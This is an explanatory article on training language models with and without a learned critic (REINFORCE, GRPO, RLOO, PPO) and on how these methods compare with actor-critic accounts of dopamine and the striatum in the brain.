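# Training language models without a critic, compared with the critic in the brain

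## What a critic is, in machines and in brains

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that had better results. The part that picks actions is called the policy, or actor. Some learners also have a critic, which learns to estimate how much reward is still to come.

Brains and large language models both learn from reward, but in the standard descriptions a critic looks central to learning in brains and dispensable in language models. A leading account in neuroscience places a critic in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, and interprets the signals of dopamine neurons as errors in the critic's estimates of future reward. Many language models go through reinforcement learning without a critic. For example, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular method for training them to reason,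 compares the rewards for several answers to the same prompt instead. Much of the puzzle comes from the word "critic", which refers to several functions that a system can have separately.

### The vocabulary, in a three-turn maze

Suppose a rat runs a maze with three junctions, turning left or right at each. Three right turns lead to a box with cheese in it. Any wrong turn leads on through similar corridors to an empty box. The state is the situation the rat is in, which here means the junction it has reached and the turns behind it. Each turn is an action. The reward is 1 for the cheese and 0 for everything else, and the return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on. (Many problems also have a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The maze can do without one, so γ = 1.)

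A policy gives a probability to each action in each state. An untrained rat turns right half the time. Value, written V(s), is the average return from state s onward if the rat keeps to its current policy. For the untrained rat, the value is 1/8 at the start, 1/4 after one right turn, 1/2 after two, and 0 after any wrong turn. Values depend on both the policy and the maze. If the rat learned to turn right nine times in ten, the value of the start would rise to about 0.73, even with the cheese in the same place. The advantage of an action is how much the average return after taking it exceeds the value of the state. For the untrained rat, a right turn at the first junction leads to a state with value 1/4, so its advantage is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

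A language model working on an arithmetic problem fits the same scheme, with some differences. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a checking program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook by Lambert, lists the differences: the policy starts out pretrained instead of random, the reward usually covers the whole answer, there is usually no discounting, and the standard setup treats the entire answer as a single action.

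### The REINFORCE rule and its baseline

The simplest way to train a policy needs no critic. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out a class of learning rules under the name REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". In modern notation the rule is

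Δθ = α (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the policy's weights, α is a small positive step size, G is the return and b is the baseline. The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the chosen action a more likely in state s. The update makes an action more likely if the return that follows is above b, and less likely if it is below. When a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, Williams's version adds up the directions for all the steps and multiplies the sum by that reward minus the baseline.

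Subtracting b looks as if it should bias the learning. It does not, as long as b does not depend on the action taken. Leaving out the sign and the step size, the baseline's average contribution to the update in state s is

Σₐ π(a|s) b ∇ log π(a|s) = b Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π ∇ log π = ∇π, and the last uses the fact that the action probabilities sum to 1 for any weights.

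The baseline does change how noisy the updates are. Suppose a policy with one weight chooses between two equally likely actions with rewards of 10 and 11, and ∇ log π is +1/2 for the better action and −1/2 for the worse. Without a baseline, the update (again leaving out α) is +5.5 or −5, depending on which action is chosen. The average, +0.25, points in the right direction, but individual updates are about twenty times as large, so a learner needs many samples to detect it. With b = 10.5, the update is +0.25 for either action. Not every baseline helps this much, and a badly chosen one adds noise.

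Williams's theorem does not rank baselines. His paper suggests a running average of past rewards, possibly adjusted to the current input, and reports only a general belief that such comparisons improve performance. An estimate of V(s) is a natural choice because some states are good whatever the agent does next. The estimate can come from a critic, or from the average result of several attempts from the same state if the learner can return to it. Returning is easy for a language model, since a program can run the same prompt sixteen times, but hard for a rat.

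### The temporal-difference error

REINFORCE has to wait for the end of the run, and with a single baseline it then gives every step the same credit or blame. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains how a critic gets around both limits. If the value estimates are correct, the value of a state equals, on average, the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The amount by which two neighbouring estimates miss this condition is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

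δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward on the step and s′ the state it leads to. An actor-critic learner uses the same δ to train both of its parts:

critic: V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

actor: θ ← θ + αδ ∇ log π(a|s)

with η as the critic's step size. A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic's estimate, so the estimate for s goes up and so does the probability of the action. The effects on later errors differ, however. The critic's updates push δ towards zero, while the actor's updates favour actions that make it positive.

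The critic here learns from its own later estimates, which researchers call bootstrapping. Barto compares this to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind", because each step also brings in a real reward, which tends to make the later estimate a little more accurate than the earlier one.

In the maze, suppose the critic starts with every value at 0 and η is 1/2, and ignore the failed runs. On the first successful run, δ is 0, 0 and 1 at the three turns, so only the last turn gets credit, and the value of the third junction rises to 1/2. On the second, δ is 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and on the third it is 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The error moves back from the cheese towards the start of the maze, and shrinks at the cheese as the critic learns to predict the reward. Once the rat reliably turns right and the critic's values are correct, δ is 0 at every turn and learning stops.

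The rat in the earlier example, which turns right half the time, now has a critic whose values are already correct for that policy. It turns right, then wrongly turns left, and finds no cheese whichever way it turns next. The table compares three possible weights on each turn.

| Turn | Value before and after | Reward minus the start's value | Reward minus the value before the turn | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
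| Right (correct) | 1/8, then 1/4 | −1/8 | −1/8 | +1/8 |
| Left (wrong) | 1/4, then 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Either way | 0, then 0 | −1/8 | 0 | 0 |

A single baseline gives all three turns the same negative weight. A separate baseline for each state gives zero weight to the last turn, which could not have mattered, but still gives the correct first turn a negative weight. Only the TD error gives the first turn a positive weight. REINFORCE is noisy here but correct on average. A correct first turn leads to cheese a quarter of the time, so its average weight is 1/4 − 1/8 = +1/8, exactly the TD error. The actor-critic learner has less noise, but errors in the critic's values can cause errors in what the actor learns.

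Some textbooks call a value estimate a "critic" only when it is used for bootstrapping, and a "baseline" when the learner only subtracts it from the return. Language-model researchers use "critic" more loosely. Lambert uses it for the value network in PPO (proximal policy optimization, a method that limits the size of each policy update), and also describes the network's output as a learned baseline.

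### The parts in a language model

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. They then use supervised fine-tuning to train it on examples of instructions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model produces its own answers and learns from rewards. The recipe for InstructGPT, from around the time of ChatGPT's release, used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. Later recipes have more stages and far more reinforcement learning. By 2026 some developers were training separate specialists and then merging their skills into one model. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists.

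After long pretraining, a language model already has a fair chance of giving a reasonable answer, so reinforcement learning can start from attempts that sometimes succeed. By contrast, the rat seldom reaches the reward by turning at random, and its critic has to assign credit for that reward to the earlier turns.

The reward itself can come from a reward model, a network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model and a critic both output a number for quality, but Lambert distinguishes them by what they predict. A reward model scores a finished answer. A critic, or value function, estimates the expected return from the current state, at every token, and is trained on the policy's own recent answers. In the maze, the reward model corresponds to the cheese and the critic to the expectation of cheese. In RLVR (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards),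 a program that checks the answer or runs tests on the code replaces the reward model, and developers still have to decide whether to train a critic.

Barto's terms can add to the confusion because he divides the critic inside an animal into two parts. The fixed part, which evolved, scores the current sensory input and corresponds to the reward function. The adaptive part learns to predict those scores, and only this part would usually be called a critic today.

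### The parts in a brain

Nearly all of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, sends the striatum signals about what the animal senses, its internal state and its movements. The striatum's output runs through other deep structures and back to frontal and motor areas of the cortex, so it can influence what the animal does next. The dorsal (upper) part of the striatum is mainly involved in selecting actions, while the ventral (lower) part is more involved in reward, including how good or bad a sensation is.

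Dopamine neurons have their cell bodies in the midbrain, mostly in two clusters, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta. They are few, but each one branches to make roughly 500,000 contacts. Many of these contacts are on the same tiny spines of striatal neurons that receive cortical fibres, so dopamine is well placed to control how the connections between cortex and striatum change.

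In the actor-critic account, the ventral striatum would learn V(s), the dorsal striatum would hold the policy, and a brief burst or dip of dopamine would carry δ to both. The same signal can train both parts because their synapses would follow different rules. In Barto's sketch, a synapse in the critic changes according to its recent input and δ, while in the actor the change also depends on a trace of whether the synapse's own neuron took part in the chosen action. Barto noted that δ closely resembles the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys working for food. *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning* (Wen, Ogura and Matsushima, 2016) reported striatal neurons in chicks whose firing resembled value predictions.

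Barto also warned against reading the actor in the diagram as the whole animal and the critic as a trainer outside it. An animal probably contains many learning subsystems of this kind, and the "actions" of some are signals to other parts of the brain rather than movements. Finding a critic in one circuit would therefore not show that the whole brain learns this way.

### Three jobs for a critic

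In the equations above, the critic only helps update other weights. It supplies a baseline and, with bootstrapping, also spreads credit over the steps. Developers can delete it after training without changing the policy's behavior, because the policy computes its probabilities from the state alone. The proof above also shows that the baseline doesn't have to come from a critic, since any number that doesn't depend on the chosen action leaves the average update unchanged.

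A critic can also guide action at run time, when the system acts. A chess program can estimate the value of the position after each legal move and play the move with the best result. An animal could use a falling estimate as a cue to give up on a patch of food. In brains, this use is hard to tell apart from the baseline, because an animal learns while it acts and the same burst of dopamine could do both. The two are easier to separate in language models, because developers normally fix the weights before release, and by then a value network trained alongside the policy is no longer in use. "Critic-free" means only that nobody fitted a value estimate during training. A policy trained purely to produce good answers might still develop internal activity that tracks its chances of success, and might use it.

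The boldest proposal is that the critic stores an agent's preferences. If an agent plans its way towards the states with the highest estimated value, its preferences are in the critic's weights, where a developer might hope to read or change them. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this view of people. One commenter objected that heroin would greatly excite their reward system, yet it would be wrong to say that they prefer it. A signal that would train the actor if something happened is not yet a preference in the person who plans and acts today.

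The comment attributes that excitement to the critic, but the example establishes only that a preference differs from whatever would produce a large reward. In someone who has never taken heroin, the strong response belongs to the innate reward system, and a critic that learns only from that person's own rewards has no data on the drug. V(s) also assumes the current policy, so if that policy never leads to heroin, the drug's reward adds nothing to the value of any state. The preference might still lie in the critic, the policy, or a planner that draws on both.

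## How language models are trained without a critic

Developers used a critic when they first trained chatbots on human feedback. The early recipes were based on PPO, and Lambert writes that people in the field largely knew ChatGPT had used a variant of it. This kind of training uses four networks: the policy, a reward model, a copy of the policy frozen before reinforcement learning, and the critic.

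In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek replaced the critic with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. The critic in PPO is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It can also be hard to train, because it has to be accurate at every token, while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

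### One GRPO update, step by step

Suppose the prompt is an arithmetic problem. The training program saves a copy of the current policy, π_old, and samples a group of G answers from it. In this example G is 8. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question in DeepSeekMath and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model that made GRPO widely known.

Next, each answer gets a reward. DeepSeekMath used a reward model to assign it. For maths and code, DeepSeek-R1 used fixed rules that check the final answer and its format. In this example, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and two of the eight answers are correct.

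The program then turns the rewards r₁ to r_G into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If all eight answers had been correct, or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

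Every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage. If a correct answer contains a false start, the tokens of the false start also get +1.73. If a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one slip, the tokens in all ten steps get −0.58. The single baseline in the maze had the same weakness, since it gave the rat's correct first turn a negative weight. DeepSeekMath also includes a version in which a second kind of reward model scores each step of the reasoning. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that end at or after it, so tokens in the same answer can have different advantages without a critic.

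The last step changes the policy's weights. For token t of answer i, let ρᵢₜ be the probability that the new policy gives the token, divided by the probability that π_old gave it. GRPO adjusts the weights to increase

J(θ) = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL(π_θ, π_ref)

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Before the first adjustment, the new and old policies are the same and every ratio is 1. The gradient for each token is then Aᵢ ∇ log π, scaled by the answer's length, which is REINFORCE with the group mean as its baseline and an extra division by the standard deviation.

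Clipping matters when the program makes several adjustments using the same answers. Suppose ε is 0.2. Once a token from a correct answer becomes more than 1.2 times as likely as it was, clipping stops it from contributing to the gradient. A token from a wrong answer stops contributing once it becomes less than 0.8 times as likely as it was. If updates to other tokens push a token in the wrong direction, clipping does not apply, and the gradient still pushes it back.

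The effect of clipping depends on the settings. DeepSeekMath made only one update for each batch of answers, so every ratio was 1 and nothing was clipped. In the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, ε was 10, which put the lower limit at −9. A ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so clipping could affect only tokens that were in above-average answers and had become more than eleven times as likely.

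The final term in J is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref. D_KL measures the difference between the two policies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and to 0.001 in R1, where it also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Many developers now leave this term out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that they left it out because it keeps the policy close to text on which a reward model is accurate, and a rule that checks answers isn't limited to such text.

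### Two close relatives: Dr. GRPO and RLOO

Liu and colleagues also proposed a simpler version, which they named Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It leaves out the division by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

Another method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each answer with the average of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

In the example, a correct answer has a baseline of 1/7, because one of the other seven answers is correct. A wrong answer has a baseline of 2/7, because two of the other seven are correct.

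| Method | Each of the 2 correct answers | Each of the 6 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |

In every row, the positive number is three times the size of the negative one, so for a single question the three formulas differ only in the size of the step. When a batch contains several questions, dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts, because the standard deviation differs between them. With right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO advantages depend only on p, the share of correct answers. They are √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one, a result that *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) credits to Mroueh. If one answer out of eight is correct, it gets +2.65, but if four are correct, each gets +1.

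RLOO deals with a small flaw in the group mean. The proof that a baseline adds no bias requires the baseline not to depend on the action, but the group mean includes the reward of the very answer it is judging. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, work out the effect by separating that reward from the others:

rᵢ − mean(r) = (1 − 1/G) rᵢ − (1/G) Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

The other answers are independent of answer i, so the last term contributes nothing on average. The average update is therefore 1 − 1/G times the true gradient (7/8 of it in the example) and points in the same direction. Multiplying the Dr. GRPO advantage by G/(G − 1) gives the RLOO advantage (0.75 × 8/7 ≈ 0.86), so the two methods differ only in step size.

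Dr. GRPO's second change, unrelated to the baseline, is to stop dividing each answer's contribution by its length. Under GRPO's division, each token has a weight of −0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens. The division therefore favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter ones when they are correct.

During DeepSeek's training, the model's answers grew steadily longer, and many people took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the length division may account for some of the growth. When they removed both divisions, wrong answers no longer kept getting longer. But they found the same length division in popular open-source code for PPO, so dropping the critic did not cause this problem.

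### The group mean as an estimate of value

With right-or-wrong rewards, the value of a prompt is the current policy's chance of answering correctly. The group mean estimates that chance from newly sampled answers. If the true chance is 1/4, the estimate is typically off by about 0.15 with eight answers, 0.11 with sixteen and 0.05 with sixty-four. GRPO therefore estimates value by sampling answers instead of training a network to predict it.

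The group mean exists only after all the answers are finished and scored, whereas a critic can use its experience of other questions to predict the reward before the model writes anything. The program uses the mean for one update and then discards it. If the same question comes up again, the program computes a new mean from a new group of answers. The estimate never lags behind a changing policy, as a critic's can, but no weights store it and the released model has no access to it. It also covers only one state, the bare prompt, and gives no value for a half-written answer. The group mean supplies a baseline, which is only one of the three jobs a critic can have.

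It does that job well. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compared it with an ideal that no developer could build: an "oracle" algorithm whose baseline is the prompt's true value. Their main analysis covers a simplified GRPO that uses the leave-one-out mean and has no standard deviation, clipping or penalty term. They showed that its update is a U-statistic, which is an average of some function over all the groups of a given size that one can draw from a sample. Here the groups are pairs of answers, and the function is

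h(i, j) = ½ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(∇ log π(oᵢ) − ∇ log π(oⱼ))

The eight answers in the example form 28 pairs, and 12 of these contain one correct answer and one wrong one. Each of the 12 makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong one less likely. The other 16 contribute nothing because the two answers in each pair have equal rewards. The RLOO advantages in the table give the same total.

Statisticians have studied such averages since the 1940s, and a standard result splits the error into two uncorrelated parts. Zhou and colleagues found that the first part is exactly the error that the oracle would make with the same number of answers. Its mean square shrinks in proportion to 1/G. The second part comes from estimating the value from the group. Its mean square shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/G², so knowing the true value of the prompt would hardly help if the group were large enough.

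One test of this used 500 arithmetic questions and three versions, of increasing ability, of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The error in the gradient was largest in every case when there was no baseline. With the group mean as the baseline, the error was close to the oracle's at eight answers per question and nearly the same at 32 or 64.

The theory also shows that the best group size is a compromise. With a fixed number of answers per update, larger groups give better baselines but allow fewer questions. According to Zhou and colleagues, the best size depends on the model and the data but not on the budget. The evidence for this is weaker. When they trained a model on grade-school maths problems, groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the first, but most of the differences were within the noise. On harder problems, with a larger model and a single run per setting, the best size was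 64 for two budgets and 128 for the largest.

This oracle gives only the value of the prompt, whereas a PPO critic gives a separate value at each token. The proof that no other baseline does better in the limit of large groups covers only baselines that depend on the prompt alone, so it does not rule out a benefit from a good PPO critic. The proof also assumes that an answer's reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of its gradient. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, PPO generally did best when each update used few answers.

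*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) argues that critic-free training carries information about value in another form. To compute an update, the training software works backwards through the network to calculate how changes in the network's internal states would affect the quantity that training is increasing. In an idealized model where every step is smooth, this backward signal equals, on average, the gradient of the value, which is the direction in which a small change to the current state would most increase the expected reward.

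Real language models choose discrete tokens, which interrupts the backward signal at every choice. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that much of the signal bypasses these interruptions through attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier parts of the text, especially when the model is nearly certain of each token. The mathematics is more convincing for the idealized model than for GRPO on maths problems, because it requires a reward that changes smoothly with the action, and an answer checker returns only 0 or 1. Even if the argument holds for real models, the signal exists only during an update, so the finished model cannot use it while writing an answer.

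### How the method spread, and who uses it now

DeepSeek used GRPO in its general-purpose models V2 and V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), but the method drew most of its attention with the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, the company applied GRPO directly to the pretrained V3 network, without supervised fine-tuning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The result showed that a large model could learn to write long chains of reasoning without a critic to assign credit within them, though it does not by itself show that a critic would have done worse.

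Other groups soon copied the method. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, lists GRPO as the algorithm for Skywork-OR1, Light-R1, Mini-R1 and DeepScaleR, among others. By June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) was describing R1's training pipeline as the de facto reference for reinforcement learning on reasoning.

Developers have since changed many details while keeping the group comparison. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves out the division by the standard deviation and describes this as recent practice. GSPO and CISPO address a side effect of clipping: a rare but important token, such as the start of a new line of reasoning, can quickly exceed the limit and drop out of the update. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. CISPO limits the weight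 on each token without removing the token from the update. Lambert lists both as using group-relative advantages, so neither needs a critic.

Critic-free training still seems to be the usual choice for open models, though a less settled one than in 2025. The best recent evidence is a general description rather than a count. In 2026, Wei and colleagues wrote that the open-source community had "largely abandoned critics" since DeepSeek-R1, citing memory, simplicity and the unreliability of learned value estimates. They also reported renewed interest in critics after several newer methods that use them did well against GRPO.

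Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seldom disclose which training algorithm they use, so outsiders do not know whether the strongest current models were trained with a critic. Outsiders might not be able to tell even with access to the weights, because developers can discard a critic before release.

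## What a learned critic adds to language-model training

In language-model training with PPO, the critic is usually a separate network whose output layer gives one number instead of a score for each possible next token. Another design uses less memory and computation by adding this output layer to the policy network, so that the policy and critic share most of their weights.

The training program fits the critic by regression. Once the policy has written a batch of answers and a checker has scored them, the program adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the average of

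(V(sₜ) − target)²

over all the tokens. The simplest target is the answer's final reward. If a quarter of the answers that continue from similar half-written texts are correct, the best prediction is 0.25, although no answer ever gets that reward. With bootstrapping, the target also includes the critic's own estimates for later tokens.

### How λ sets the reliance on the critic

PPO then has to turn the critic's estimates into an advantage for each token. The usual method, generalized advantage estimation, adds up the TD errors from that token to the end of the answer:

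Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the first TD error counts. At 1, the intermediate estimates cancel out and leave the final reward minus V(sₜ), so the critic supplies only a baseline.

The rat that correctly turned right and then wrongly turned left had TD errors of +1/8, −1/4 and 0. The advantage of its first turn is +1/8 if λ is 0, 0 if λ is 1/2, and −1/8 if λ is 1. The lower λ is, the less the mistake on the second turn counts against the first.

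This works only if the critic is accurate. Suppose the critic estimates the value after the first right turn as 0 instead of the correct 1/4. With λ at 0, that turn gets 0 − 1/8 = −1/8 on every run, so training discourages the correct choice. With λ at 1, the mistaken estimate cancels out and the average is still +1/8. Lowering λ therefore usually reduces noise but adds bias from the critic's mistakes, and a larger batch reduces only the noise.

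### Repairing the critic for long answers

A common setting, λ = 0.95, causes trouble in long answers. A TD error 100 tokens ahead has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the final reward has little effect on the advantages of early tokens. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this was one of two reasons why PPO failed on long reasoning. The other was the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model tends to give unfinished answers low scores, so the copied critic's estimate rose as the text grew, whatever the text contained. Early tokens had more of these rises ahead of them, so their advantages were inflated. The model's answers became shorter and its accuracy fell.

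Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance first trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy. They also set λ to 1 in the critic's targets and kept a lower value for the policy's advantages. PPO's score on recent AIME problems rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

The same company's next method, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the answer, L:

λ = 1 − 1/(kL)

Here k sets how far ahead the sum reaches, as a share of the answer's length. With VAPO's k of 0.05, each token's update depends mainly on the TD errors in the next 5% or so of the answer. Starting from a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024. On the same base model, plain PPO scored 5, DeepSeek's GRPO 47, and DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, 50. Without the critic's preliminary training, VAPO's score fell to 11.

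Only three of VAPO's seven changes to PPO concern value estimates, so its results don't isolate the effect of the critic. Three of the other changes came from DAPO or GRPO. The remaining one was extra training to imitate correct answers, and VAPO scored 54 without it. The critic may therefore account for only about four points of VAPO's lead over DAPO.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for further faults by training a small model on 1,460 problems it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly full reward on these problems, but with plain PPO the reward rose and then collapsed. Changing the clipping rule prevented the collapse when λ was 1, but training became unstable again at 0.99, where the critic's errors could enter the policy's updates. The critic predicted values below 0 or above 1, which are impossible when every reward is 0 or 1.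 Forcing its output into that range made training stable.

The usual check on a critic, how well it predicts its targets, also proved misleading. Bootstrapped targets contained the critic's own earlier estimates, so it seemed to predict them almost perfectly. Qi and colleagues therefore trained it on final rewards alone. They also stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, because true advantages shrink towards zero as a policy approaches perfection, and rescaling then magnifies the remaining noise.

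With these repairs, a critic-based method that used one answer per prompt did better than Dr. GRPO with 16 answers per prompt on a set of about 40,300 maths problems, when both used the same total number of answers. It also did better with one of two larger models and about equally well with the other. On open-ended tasks with a grading rubric, it learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. These comparisons don't count the critic's memory and computation. There may be more faults, since *EasyPPO* (2026) traces instability to how overlong answers are handled and to differences in how noisy the returns are.

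### Batch size and the choice between PPO and GRPO

Most comparisons of this kind use a single batch size, meaning the number of answers per policy update. Wei and colleagues varied it across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy-update rule and number of answers per update, but computed advantages differently. GRPO normally used 16 answers per prompt, and PPO used one.

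The experiments covered three kinds of task:

- In the control tasks, a small network swung up a pendulum or made a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, move forward. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 steps, with a single reward at the end.
- In maths, Qwen2.5-3B trained on 10,000 problems and took five benchmark tests.
- In the terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-4B worked as an agent, typing commands over as many as 64 turns until hidden tests scored the result.

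The table shows the outcome for three levels of bootstrapping. "GRPO from 256" means that GRPO led at a batch size of 256 and every larger size tested. "Level from 256" means that PPO no longer led at 256 or above, and the two tied at the largest size. A difference counted as a lead only if it exceeded twice its standard error.

| Task | Heavy bootstrapping (k = 0.1) | Lighter (k = 0.5) | Lightest (k = 1.5) |
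|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
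| Maths | GRPO from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal agent | Not tested | Level from 2,048 | Level from 2,048 |

PPO generally led at small batch sizes. In maths, with four answers per update, the best PPO variant averaged 43.0% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for GRPO. With 4,096 answers, GRPO scored 48.1%, level with the two lighter PPO variants and ahead of the heavy one, which scored 46.9%. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, but at 2,048 all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

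The terminal results are the least certain, because each setting had only one training run, compared with three for the maths results and five for the control results. Their error bars come from testing the same trained model eight times, so they don't measure how much a second training run might differ. All the PPO runs rescaled advantages within each batch, which Qi and colleagues advise against, so a better critic might stay ahead for longer.

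Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by the direction of the updates. Their first measure, alignment (c), is the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true policy gradient. It is 1 if the two point the same way, and bias can lower it. The second, the noise scale (ν), measures the variation between answers relative to the size of the average update. With B answers in a batch, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is about

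c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, and PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000. With 100 answers, PPO's update has a cosine of 0.24 and GRPO's has 0.16. The two methods are equal at about 4,300 answers. With 100,000 answers, GRPO reaches 0.98, while PPO reaches 0.80, its limit.

The measurements supporting this explanation come only from the control tasks, where about two million episodes gave a close estimate of the true gradient. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's in every comparison after early training, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for 5-step episodes to 4,032 for 200-step ones, which fits its need for larger batches on longer tasks. Language-model training uses a different optimizer and trains on slightly outdated answers, so the link between gradient direction and progress is weaker there.

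Bootstrapping added very little in the control tasks. At every batch size, PPO without bootstrapping (λ = 1) scored within 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, of PPO with the lightest bootstrapping. A separate baseline for each state was therefore enough to keep PPO ahead in the longer HalfCheetah tasks.

The critic's benefit also has to justify the extra computation it requires. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update scored about the same as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The estimate excludes about 50 hours of preliminary critic training, but PPO still used far less computation with those hours included. At 2,048 answers, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. A critic is therefore worth training mainly when answers are scarce or take a lot of time or computation to produce.

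In an earlier study, *Learning Without Critics?*, De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) got results less favourable to GRPO. They compared it with PPO on five classical control tasks, with ten runs per setting. PPO did much better on all except CartPole, a short task of balancing a pole on a cart. Even on CartPole, PPO often reached the maximum score before getting worse, and its settings had not been tuned to prevent the decline.

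But this version of GRPO grouped episodes with different starting states, which made the group mean a worse estimate of value, because a high return could reflect an easy start instead of good actions. Smaller groups generally did better than larger ones, and de Oliveira and colleagues suspect this mixing is the reason. PPO also updated its policy every 128 steps, while the critic-free methods waited for whole episodes. Still, the result shows that a group mean is a poor replacement for a critic when a learner can't retry the same situation.

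### Why training works without a critic

De Oliveira and colleagues point to three conditions that help critic-free training in language models: a single final reward, a clear end to each attempt, and a strong pretrained policy. Being able to rerun a prompt and use large batches also helps.

The value-gradient hypothesis of Asadulaev and colleagues offers a further explanation. In their idealized model, each action is a smooth function of the state and some random noise. Let gₜ be the gradient of the return from step t with respect to the state at that step. The chain rule gives

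gₜ = Dr + γ(Df)ᵀ gₜ₊₁

where Dr is the effect of a small change in the state on the immediate reward, and Df is its effect on the next state. Both include the effect of the change on the action. Because the noise does not depend on the state, averaging and differentiating can change places:

E[gₜ | sₜ = s] = ∇ₛ E[Rₜ | sₜ = s] = ∇ₛ V(s)

where Rₜ is the return from step t. Each backward pass therefore samples the slope of value but not its level, so it indicates which change to the state would help, but not how likely success is.

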